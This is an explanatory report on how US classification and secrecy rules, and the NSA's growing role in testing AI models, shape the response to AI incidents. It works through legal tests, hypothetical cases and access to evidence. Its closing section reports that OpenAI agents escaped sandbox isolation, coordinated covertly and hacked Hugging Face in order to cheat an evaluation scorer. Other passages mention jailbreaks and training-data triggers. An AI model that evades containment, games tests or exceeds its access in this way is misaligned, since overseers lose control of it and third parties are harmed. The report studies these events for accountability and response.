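# Classification and secrecy when intelligence agencies lead AI incident response

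## Classified information and the role of intelligence agencies in AI incidents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or in which someone discovers a dangerous capability or weakness in one. Examples include a model breaking into another company's network and the discovery, before any harm occurs, that a model could do so.

Responding to an incident takes information that no single organisation has. The company that trained the model knows how it works, the businesses that run it know what it did on their machines, and public authorities know who else is exposed. In the United States, intelligence agencies now hold some of this information too. The director of national intelligence, who oversees them, has chaired the federal task force on AI since October 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, breaks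 codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks, examines AI models before their release. These agencies classify much of what they know, which means they formally restrict access to it because disclosure could damage national security. An engineer or state official responding to an incident may not be allowed to read it.

### How classification works

The US government classifies information at three levels, according to the harm that an unauthorised release could do. Information is Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be "exceptionally grave". Information must also meet certain legal tests before an official may classify it.

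To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, an official finding that they may receive such information up to a stated level. Investigators first look into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, which often takes months. Even with a clearance, a person may see only the classified information that their work requires, a rule known as need to know. For example, a Top Secret clearance would not entitle an analyst who studies submarines to see a Top Secret report on a chatbot.

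Agencies also protect their most sensitive material with compartments, which are closed lists of people who may know about one programme or one source. An agency "reads in" each new person by name, so two colleagues with the same clearance may be unable to discuss their work with each other. Agencies can also mark a report "originator control" (ORCON), which means nobody may pass it on without the consent of the agency that wrote it. If the NSA sends the Treasury an ORCON report on an AI incident, the Treasury cannot forward it to the Federal Reserve without the NSA's consent, even if the Treasury considers the matter urgent.

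People read compartmented material in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room built to prevent eavesdropping. Visitors leave their phones outside, and the computers inside connect only to classified networks. This is awkward for an AI company because its engineers diagnose models on the company's own machines and cannot bring the classified evidence there.

Agencies usually guard their sources and methods (the people, intercepts and techniques by which they learn things) more closely than the facts themselves. Suppose an agency learns that a hacking group abroad has tried to run a stolen AI model and that the first attempt crashed. News of the crash is useless in itself, but if the group's members mentioned it only in one private chat, any of them who reads about it in a public warning will know that an outsider is reading the chat. The group will move to another channel,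 and the agency will miss the second attempt.

### Who knows what in an incident

Incident response consists of six tasks, which overlap in practice. In the table below, the developer is the company that trained the model, and the operator is the organisation, such as a hospital or bank, that runs the model or owns the computers it has affected.

| Task | What it involves | Who holds the needed knowledge |
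|---|---|---|
| Detect | Noticing that something has gone wrong | The operator, from its logs, or the developer, from monitoring its model. An intelligence agency, if the first sign appears abroad |
| Diagnose | Finding out why the system behaved as it did | The developer, which has the model, the training records and the staff who understand them |
| Contain | Shutting the system down, cutting its access or blocking an attacker | The developer, if it hosts the model. The operator, for its own network and its own copies |
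| Warn | Working out who else is exposed and reaching them | Regulators and state agencies, which know the local hospitals, banks and utilities. An intelligence agency, if an adversary is using the same weakness |
| Recover | Restoring services and repairing damage | The operator, with state agencies where public services have failed |
| Review | Establishing what failed and what to change | All of them. A regulator may have the legal power to demand records |

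When an AI incident is a domestic accident, others know more about it than the intelligence agencies do. That changes when a foreign government has stolen a model or is using one to attack. The developer can explain how the model works but has little idea who is behind the attack or where the next one will come, while an intelligence agency may know both. Responders often cannot tell an accident from an attack on the first day, which is one reason to involve the agencies early. Once the agencies are involved, classified and unclassified information begin to mix.

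### How intelligence agencies came to the front in 2026

The NSA's formal role in model testing dates from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether a model in training will be covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

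Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) pointed out that the decision to designate a model belongs to the head of an intelligence agency, the NSA director, and not to a civilian body like the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards laboratory. The order gives NIST's director a consulting role in the framework as a whole, but does not include that director among the officials whom the NSA director consults before designating a model. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasted the classified benchmark with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public. Developers can judge their own position from the European criteria, but in the United States they depend on the agencies, which share their assessments "as appropriate".

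The framework itself also stayed private. On 4 August, officials went over a draft in Washington with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it, so only the companies that chose to take part would know the details. The timing was poor because OpenAI had confirmed the month before that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described the same talks as work on secret safety measures and reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

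Officials can keep a document secret without classifying it, by declining to publish it. Forlini found it unclear whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid comment from outside experts, or something else. A company can discuss an unpublished document that isn't classified with its own engineers as far as its agreement with the government allows, but discussing a classified one requires clearances and a secure room.

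The framework that developers discussed in August was voluntary, but they were under more pressure to cooperate than that word suggests, because they had all seen what the government could do without one. In June, Forlini recounts, the government had effectively taken two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, and had then worked with the company on their security before they returned. It also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave it early access to a cybersecurity model the same month.

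Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). DiMolfetta reported that the NSA was taking a key role in the new testing programme, but the deputy director did not say which companies were participating.

The fullest account of what the NSA does with this access did not appear until December, in VandeHei's (2026) *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. VandeHei reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and could not fully explain why officials keep it quiet. The article names neither the models nor the officials behind the account, so the scale of the practice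 is hard to judge. The account is still believable, because the June export controls were a public example of the same practice. The practice also need not contradict the executive order, because the clause against licensing limits only what that part of the order authorises, and the government can act under other laws.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Alongside the testing programme, the White House sought public promises from the companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

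The accord is a pledge of self-regulation in four voluntary steps. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to evaluate the auditors' reports. The text says it may "make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court will enforce it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, said that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion".

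Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

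*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that Clayton, the intelligence chief, would now lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, which is far from the usual work of a post Congress created in 2004 to coordinate the intelligence agencies.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that this started a 120-day window for working out how the government should handle AI, which puts the deadline at 12 February 2027. The members also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use (civilian and military) applications, and "model control and accountability".

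Two of the assignments reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) bear directly on incidents. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord, which Clayton described as the foundation for the task force's work. Michael will build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). A defence official is therefore designing the channel for reporting incidents to the government, and an intelligence official chairs the body it serves.

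After a first case, in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the leaders had already told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The October meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, describes the task force as relying on current law to make companies behave responsibly. Ferguson's role may matter more here than Clayton's, because the Federal Trade Commission, unlike the director of national intelligence, can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices.

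### A formal lead and a practical one

None of these measures orders an intelligence agency to take command when an AI incident happens. The executive order lets the NSA director designate models, but it assigned a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The Treasury was to set up the clearinghouse with the NSA and the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Gold and Stan describe the Super Intelligence Force as a policy review with a deadline and a reporting system still to be built.

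PPD-41, a 2016 presidential directive on cyber incidents, assigned lead roles for responding to a significant attack. The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, would lead the pursuit of the attacker, and the Department of Homeland Security would lead the help to victims. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would lead intelligence support for both efforts.

The intelligence agencies have a lead in AI because they have the people and the tools. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the best models (deliberately attack them to find weaknesses) and to deal with a sudden encryption crisis, the subject of a public warning in December 2026. VandeHei also thinks this "almost certainly" played a part in the choice of Clayton, who oversees the NSA. That is a journalist's inference, but a reasonable one. The NSA may not be the only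 capable agency, because the same article reports that companies took their encryption findings to both the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian testing body inside the Commerce Department.

When an agency leads the response to an AI incident because the others lack staff, it can work well during the incident because the agency understands the problem. But no written rules limit its role. A directive can state whom the lead agency must inform, who can overrule it and when its authority ends. Without those instructions, the agency falls back on its own habits, which in an intelligence agency include classification. Congress could change this arrangement by funding more testers at a civilian agency.

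### The case for intelligence leadership, and why secrecy comes with it

The easiest argument for having intelligence agencies lead is that they already have the skills. Tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work at the NSA's headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, and VandeHei reports that much of the world's most advanced code-breaking happens there. A civilian agency trying to match this would have to compete with AI companies for specialists while offering government salaries, and someone would still have to respond to incidents until it succeeded.

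Intelligence agencies' knowledge of foreign threats is hard to replace. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China might steal the companies' work on breaking encryption. A developer can look for intruders in its own network, but it cannot find out what a foreign intelligence service is planning or whether stolen files have turned up abroad. If that information affects what responders should do first, they need someone who can get it.

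Intelligence agencies can also receive sensitive reports securely. When a developer reports a dangerous weakness, attackers could steal and use a detailed description sent by ordinary email. The agencies already have protected networks, secure rooms and cleared staff on duty at night, while many regulators and state agencies would have to arrange these during the emergency.

Each of these advantages brings secrecy with it. An agency loses its sources on foreign threats once the targets learn of them, so it has good reason to withhold even routine details. Secure channels also keep information secret, because a report written on a classified network stays there until someone reviews it and clears a version for release, which may take longer than responders can wait. The officials involved also have an incentive to withhold information, since releasing too much can end a career and withholding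 too much seldom does.

Of the advantages intelligence agencies bring, technical skill inherently requires the least secrecy. When NSA staff find a flaw in an American company's model by testing it, the finding exposes no informants or intercepted communications, and the company may be the only party able to fix the flaw. There are still reasons for discretion, since publishing a flaw helps attackers until someone fixes it, and the tests may draw on the agency's own techniques for breaking into systems. These reasons vary from one finding to the next, but the June order classified the whole benchmarking process from the start.

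## Deciding what in an AI incident may be classified

An official who wants to classify a fact about an AI incident must apply Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009 and is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, told agencies in March 2026 that the order governs how they handle classified information (*ISOO Notice 2026-01*, 2026). A notice from September defines classified information by the same order (*ISOO Notice 2026-07*, 2026).

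Presidents have written nearly all of these rules, so a president could change the tests below without asking Congress. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers (Knight First Amendment Institute, *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, 2026).

### The four tests

The order, whose text is on the White House's *21st Century Government* page, allows classification only if all of these conditions hold:

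1. **Authority.** The person deciding has "original classification authority". The president and vice president have it, as do the agency heads the president designates and the officials to whom they delegate it in writing.
2. **Government ownership or control.** The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone else produce it, or controls it.
3. **Subject.** The information concerns one of eight listed subjects. Those most likely to fit an AI incident are intelligence activities, sources, methods and cryptology; scientific or technological matters relating to national security; and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure relating to national security. Information from foreign governments is also on the list.
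4. **Damage.** The official reasonably expects that unauthorised release would damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The damage test is easiest to meet when a warning comes from an ally, because the order presumes that leaking a foreign government's information causes harm. In other cases, an official who has significant doubt about the need to classify must leave the information unclassified, and one who doubts the level must pick the lower one. Nobody can sue over a breach of the rule on doubt, because the order says the rule creates no rights that a court could review.

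Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of something that needs no protection. If government testers accidentally let a model escape onto the internet, their agency couldn't classify the episode to hide the mistake. It could still classify the layout of the network the model escaped from, and if both are in one report, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the report was classified to protect the layout or to hide the mistake.

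The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". This clearly covers a study of why language models flatter their users. Research on code-breaking is much easier to classify because cryptology is on the order's list of subjects that may be classified. That matters for the limits on cryptography research that some people proposed in December 2026.

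### Original and derivative classification

Original classification is the first decision that a fact needs protection, and few people are authorized to make it. In fiscal year 2024, 19 agencies reported 1,661 such officials, 694 of whom could classify up to Top Secret, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

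Most people with clearances can classify only derivatively. They quote or summarise material that someone has already classified, or follow a classification guide, an agency's written list of what to mark and at what level. They must carry the marking into the new document. In the 2017 fiscal year, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, a ratio of more than 800 to one. Those are the last government-wide figures, and the Knight First Amendment Institute explains that the oversight office stopped publishing them because the agencies' data were poor.

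Most of the markings on an AI incident will therefore come from people who have not assessed what damage disclosure would cause. An analyst who copies a sentence from a Secret report into an incident summary must mark that sentence Secret, even if the analyst thinks the official who first classified it was wrong.

Classification guides don't always help. In the 2024 fiscal year, the Information Security Oversight Office examined nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and found faults in eight. Three failed to give specific reasons for classifying or left too much of the decision to the reader. The sample was small and included no guides from the NSA or the CIA. But AI incidents are new, so even a careful guide may have no entry for something like a transcript of a model's reasoning, and an analyst in a hurry will probably use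 the closest entry.

### Applying the tests to five items

Suppose a foreign group uses an American company's model to break into several water utilities, and an NSA official has to decide what to do with five items.

The developer's logs record which accounts used the model, what they asked for and what the model did. They fail the ownership test because a private company made them for its own purposes, so the official cannot classify them, no matter how much harm releasing them might do. Giving the NSA a copy doesn't obviously change this. The order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and no agency originated these logs. The NSA can classify what its own analysts write about the logs, but the company can still show the originals to its engineers or customers.

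Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. A thief who copies them has the model. The harm could be far greater than from a leaked document, but harm alone is not enough to justify classification, and a commercial developer's weights belong to the developer. The government could classify the weights of a special version that the company trained for the NSA on classified reports, because the company produced those weights for the government. To protect commercial weights, the government needs other means, such as the export controls it placed on two Anthropic models in June. It can also help with security. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a presidential memorandum directed agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries.

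The intercept naming the attacker meets every test for classification. The NSA produced it, it concerns intelligence sources and methods, and the official can describe the damage from disclosure, which is the loss of the source. Whether the name alone may be classified is harder to decide. If a security firm has already published it, the government reveals less by confirming it, though doing so may still suggest that the government has its own source. Under the order, a leak would not automatically declassify the name.

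The NSA's test of the company's model is the most debatable item. The government produced the result, and the capabilities of systems are among the subjects listed as classifiable, so the decision depends on whether disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. A working method for turning the model against water systems would help attackers until the developer blocks it, but a score showing that the model finds software flaws slightly faster than its predecessor may not help anyone. The official also can't classify the result to spare the developer embarrassment or to shield it from a competitor. If the company's engineers later find the same flaw independently, their finding is private and unclassified, even while the NSA's report of it stays Secret.

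Whether the list of affected utilities may be classified depends on who compiled it and how. If a state regulator compiled it by telephoning its utilities, it is a state record and the order doesn't apply. If the NSA took the names from the intercept, the list reveals what the group said and is as sensitive as the intercept. If a federal agency compiled it from the utilities' own reports, the agency would have to identify some other damage from disclosure, such as the risk that more attackers would target utilities that had not yet fixed the flaw. The order requires officials to set a date or event for declassification when they classify, and in this case the event could be the last utility installing the patch, which would end that risk.

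### How company records become restricted

Companies create most of the data in an AI incident, so most of it starts out unclassified. Nuclear weapon designs are again the exception. The government has long read the Atomic Energy Act as covering designs that private people work out for themselves. If a model produced a workable design, the company's record of the conversation could therefore be restricted from the moment it existed.

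More often, the restriction begins when company data mixes with intelligence. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), the June memorandum that DiMolfetta described, gave the NSA and several departments 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies, which may include sharing threat intelligence and jointly attacking models to find weaknesses. When an analyst matches an entry in a company's log to an intercepted message, the match is classified. The order requires the analyst to mark each portion of the report as classified or unclassified. If the analyst skips this step, a timeline built mostly from the company's data becomes a Secret document.

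Classified contracts have a similar effect. If a contractor's staff produce something they believe needs classification, they must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency. The agency has 30 days to decide, which is longer than many incidents would last. In the meantime, the staff can't discuss it with colleagues who lack clearances, unless the agency uses its emergency power to disclose information to uncleared people.

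If an agency shares the results of classified benchmarking with a company, the company can end up holding a classified document about its own product. The testing methods may be secret too. NSPM-11 directed the NSA director and others to submit standard methods for testing AI "at appropriate classification levels", with publication only "where appropriate". A developer that receives a poor result may therefore be unable to find out how the testers got it or judge whether to believe it.

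The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government restrict ideas it had no part in developing. If a defence agency considers an invention dangerous to disclose, the Patent Office can order the applicant to keep it secret for up to a year, and can renew the order. An order could cover a new technique for defeating a model's safeguards, but only if someone had applied for a patent on it, so the Act is of little use in an emergency.

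An official can also call the company and ask it to say nothing. The request has no legal force, but a developer that has seen the government take a competitor's models off the market may not feel free to refuse. The official doesn't have to describe the damage disclosure would cause or set an end date for the silence. No agency counts these calls, so nobody knows how often they happen.

The government can also classify records that a company has already given to an agency, even after someone requests them under the Freedom of Information Act, as long as it has never officially released them. The agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official must take part in or direct the decision on each document.

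### Restricting information without classifying it

Agencies also hold a lot of sensitive information that is not classified, such as trade secrets, personal data and details of police investigations. This information is controlled unclassified information (CUI) when a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect it. People can read CUI without a clearance or a secure room. The table compares CUI with the alternatives.

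| Restriction | What it rests on | Whom it binds | When it ends | How to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Executive Order 13526 | Officials and others with authorised access | On a set date or event, usually within 10 years and at most 25, with exceptions for human sources and weapons designs | People with authorised access can challenge it and appeal to an interagency panel |
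| CUI | A law, regulation or government-wide policy | Agencies, and companies that agree to the rules | On a date or event that the agency must specify | Through the agency's process for challenges |
| Confidentiality agreement | A contract | Those who sign it | When the contract says | By renegotiating it or going to court |
| Informal request | Nothing | Nobody, legally | When the official says so, if ever | There is nothing to appeal |

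The federal regulation on controlled unclassified information (CUI), as reproduced by CustomsMobile, applies to companies only "indirectly", through the agreements they sign, so a developer with no such agreement can ignore a CUI marking on a copy of its own log. An agency that gives a contractor access to CUI must tell the contractor which CUI it has supplied, how to recognise CUI in the contractor's own work, and how to challenge a marking.

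CUI would usually be a better fit than classification for a list of utilities or a log containing customers' names, because a state official or an engineer could read it outside a secure facility. But *ISOO Notice 2026-01* forbids agency staff to enter CUI into AI systems connected to the internet or to infrastructure outside the agency's control, so an investigator couldn't paste a marked log into the failed commercial model to check whether it would fail again.

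Agencies have also been slow to adopt the system, which dates from 2010. By the end of the 2024 fiscal year, half of the 82 agencies that the Information Security Oversight Office tracked had completed a CUI policy. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, whose head now chairs the AI task force, expected to finish its own in December 2029.

A controlled unclassified information (CUI) marking does not by itself let an agency refuse a public-records request. The Defense Department has proposed legislation that would let the defence secretary withhold CUI, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. The NSA is part of the department, so the change could cover much of the NSA's unclassified work on AI.

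Contracts can restrict information more tightly than CUI. The June executive order provides for nondisclosure terms when developers give the government early access to their models. In November 2026 the president went further with *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (White House, 2026). Contractors must now report requests from Congress and withhold whatever the administration deems privileged, or risk losing their contracts, according to *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* (Wakeman, 2026). An AI company with federal contracts could therefore risk losing them by giving a congressional committee unclassified records of an incident.

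### When harmless facts reveal a secret together

The order lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal an association or relationship that meets the tests for classification and that the separate facts do not already reveal. This is often called the mosaic argument. *ISOO Notices*, the Information Security Oversight Office's list of current guidance, still includes a 2017 clarification of the rule.

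Suppose the NSA publishes the dates it warned six utilities, and the utilities publish the dates they were attacked. Each date is harmless alone, but together they show that every warning came two days before the attack. The attackers will conclude that someone is reading their plans, so the NSA would be right to withhold its dates.

Officials overuse the argument when they say only that a fact might fit together with others some day. That is true of any fact, so it doesn't justify withholding a particular one. To meet the order's standard, an official should be able to name the relationship that the collection would reveal, at least in a classified note, and should check whether public sources already reveal it. The rule also applies to the collection and does not make each fact in it secret. In the example, the NSA could withhold its own dates and still publish the flaw, the patch and the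 number of utilities affected. It could not keep the utilities' dates secret, because the government has no authority to classify them.

### Evidence that agencies classify too much

Official bodies have complained about overclassification for decades. In 1997 the Moynihan Commission, a bipartisan inquiry into government secrecy, urged Congress to write classification rules into law and to require a demonstrable need for each secret. Congress largely ignored it. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that security rules encouraged overclassification and that agencies gave their staff few rewards for sharing information. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* notes, but the complaints continued. The National Security Council led another review of the rules between 2022 and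 2024, which produced no new policy.

Some of the 9/11 Commission's records are still secret. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) calls for the release of a 7,000-word summary of pre-attack intelligence and 17 interview transcripts, which the Commission had wanted the public to see. The board, which advises the president and Congress, also reported that its members and the head of the oversight office discussed in November 2025 how chronic overclassification slows the sharing of intelligence. In an AI incident, slow sharing is more worrying than old records staying secret.

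None of this shows what share of classified information should not be classified, and the available statistics don't either. The Information Security Oversight Office reviewed 161 classified documents in the 2024 fiscal year and found errors in 34 per cent. The most common error was a missing list of sources, which has no bearing on whether the document should have been classified. The office's report has better evidence of carelessness. At one agency, four officials had the power to classify but had not made a classification decision in nearly 15 years, and the employees inspectors interviewed did not know their classification guide existed. Another agency's training on derivative classification left out some of the required material on what the order prohibits.

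The career incentives that favour withholding also favour high markings, which harm engineers and utility managers whom the person doing the marking will never meet. The order encourages people to challenge bad markings and forbids retaliation against them, but only people with authorised access can use the procedure, which excludes the engineers who most need the information. The Knight First Amendment Institute suggests fining the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify and paying awards to staff whose challenges succeed. Awards seem more promising, because fines would require a reliable measure of overclassification, which nobody has yet.

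There are serious reasons to mark material cautiously. Need-to-know rules limit what each analyst sees, so the analyst who writes up an intercept may not know what else depends on the same source. A detail that looks trivial could lead an adversary to an informant who is also reporting on something far more important. The agency can withhold a paragraph now and release it later if it turns out to be harmless, but it can't undo a release.

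This is a good argument for protecting intercepts and anything that would expose them, but a weak one for most test results. It also holds only if delay does little harm. In an AI incident, the withheld paragraph may describe a flaw that attackers are already using, and the utilities that needed it may have lost control of their pumps by next week.

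## Bringing the system's developers into the diagnosis

The developer's engineers are usually the best people to diagnose an AI incident, but most of them lack the clearances to read classified evidence about it. The slowest ways of giving them access take most of a year, and the fastest leave an engineer unable to discuss the problem with colleagues.

### What a diagnosis requires

When ordinary software fails, an engineer can often trace the fault to a few lines of code. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, and nobody can find the cause of a failure just by reading them, so investigators also need other evidence.

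| Evidence | What it can show | Why it is hard to use outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, including the reasoning a model writes out before it acts (its chain of thought) | What someone asked for, and what led up to each action | One run can fill thousands of pages, and companies guard raw reasoning as a trade secret |
| Tool calls, the commands a model sends to other software | Which files, accounts and websites the model touched | Investigators have to match them against the logs of those other systems |
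| Weights | Whether the fault lies in the model or in the software around it | They are too valuable to lend and need specialised hardware |
| Training records | Where a habit came from, such as a task that rewarded cheating | They come from many experiments, and often only the staff know which ones matter |
| A working copy of the whole system | Whether a suspected cause really produces the failure | Investigators need the same version, settings and connected tools |

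The working copy matters most when investigators have several plausible explanations. Suppose a model deletes a hospital's backups, and investigators suspect that an ambiguous sentence in its instructions was the cause. They can run the task a hundred times with the sentence and a hundred times without it. If the model deletes the backups in 30 of the runs with the sentence and in none of the runs without it, the sentence very probably caused the deletion. A single rerun would prove little, because the same model can respond differently to the same instructions.

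*Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a report by the think tank the Institute for Law and AI, looked at where people with these skills work. Its researchers interviewed practitioners in government, industry, universities and nonprofit organisations, sorted the expertise a crisis might require into eight categories, and reviewed the legal routes for hiring outsiders quickly. They found some expertise in government, for example at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the national laboratories, but described these teams as small and overextended. Most experts worked elsewhere, many at the frontier developers.

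The study was based on interviews, so it can't provide a headcount, and it came out before the NSA began its new testing programme. The agency has probably become better at examining models since then. But testers can learn what a model does without seeing how the company trained it, and the explanation for a failure may be in the training records.

### How secrecy interrupts the work

In the earlier example, a foreign group used an American company's model to break into water utilities, and the NSA intercepted the group's messages. Suppose the messages contain an odd sentence that the attackers use to get the model past its safeguards. The company's engineers could search for that sentence and find every session containing it within minutes. But the NSA won't tell them what it is, because the attackers have shared it only in a private chat and would notice if it stopped working. Instead,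 an official asks the company for anything unusual from the past month. The engineers send thousands of sessions, most of them from novelists, students and security testers.

The NSA could ask for all the logs and search them itself. That would work if the attackers reused an exact sentence, but less well if they kept rewording it. The agency's analysts might also not know that the company had updated the model halfway through the month, so that the same trick produced different results before and after the update.

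Giving one engineer a security clearance solves only part of the problem. She reads the intercept in a secure room, leaves her notes there and learns which safeguard failed, but the colleague who trained that safeguard has no clearance. If she asks him why it misses sentences like the ones she read, she reveals part of the intercept, and if she keeps the question vague, he can't help much. She may manage to fix the safeguard alone, but she can't record why she changed it, so another engineer may later remove the fix because it seems to serve no purpose.

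Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Suppose the agency concludes that a foreign service planted a hidden trigger in the model's training data, while the company's engineers think the attackers used an ordinary jailbreak. Removing a hidden trigger may require retraining the model, while a better filter may be enough to stop a jailbreak. An outside laboratory could help settle the matter by testing the suspected trigger, but not if the trigger is classified. The company then has to choose between expensive retraining that it can't justify to its own staff and a cheaper filter that may not work.

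### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI let outside investigators see much of the evidence, so the case gives some idea of what a classified inquiry would gain and lose.

OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) can exploit flaws in programs. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and tried to isolate the agents from the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

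Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. It had missed an earlier sign on 27 June, when a monitoring tool picked up agents probing the research network during an ExploitGym test. Staff found that the agents were using a software repository as an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI already had the data, but the managers responsible for incidents did not yet understand what the messages meant.

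OpenAI then asked two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work. The three investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. The team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, starting on 29 July, and published its findings on 26 August.

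OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the message board containing more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't read all the material, so they had AI agents search and summarise it. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for this work, and the investigators took no other payment.

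Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly, because an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in ExploitGym can't be exploited through the intended flaw. The agents looked for ways to fool the automated scorer instead, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours and rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

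Impossible tasks started much of the trouble, so removing those tasks and stopping agents from communicating would address more of it than moving the answers somewhere safer. OpenAI could have concentrated on moving the answers if the agents had only wanted to steal them.

Access to OpenAI's staff and data helped the investigators avoid mistakes. The agents had spent days trying to get around a check on how they obtained their answers, but the investigators learned that OpenAI had never switched that check on. The investigators had also thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a project, until they learned on their third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the cheating. By then OpenAI had given them a much larger set of transcripts, because they had pointed out gaps in the first set in their earlier drafts.

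The investigation had serious limits. The team could not test its explanations on the internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. For its analysis, the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5 per cent, and found that it sometimes described the agents' behaviour too charitably. The agreement also excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself had called for investigations to answer that question.

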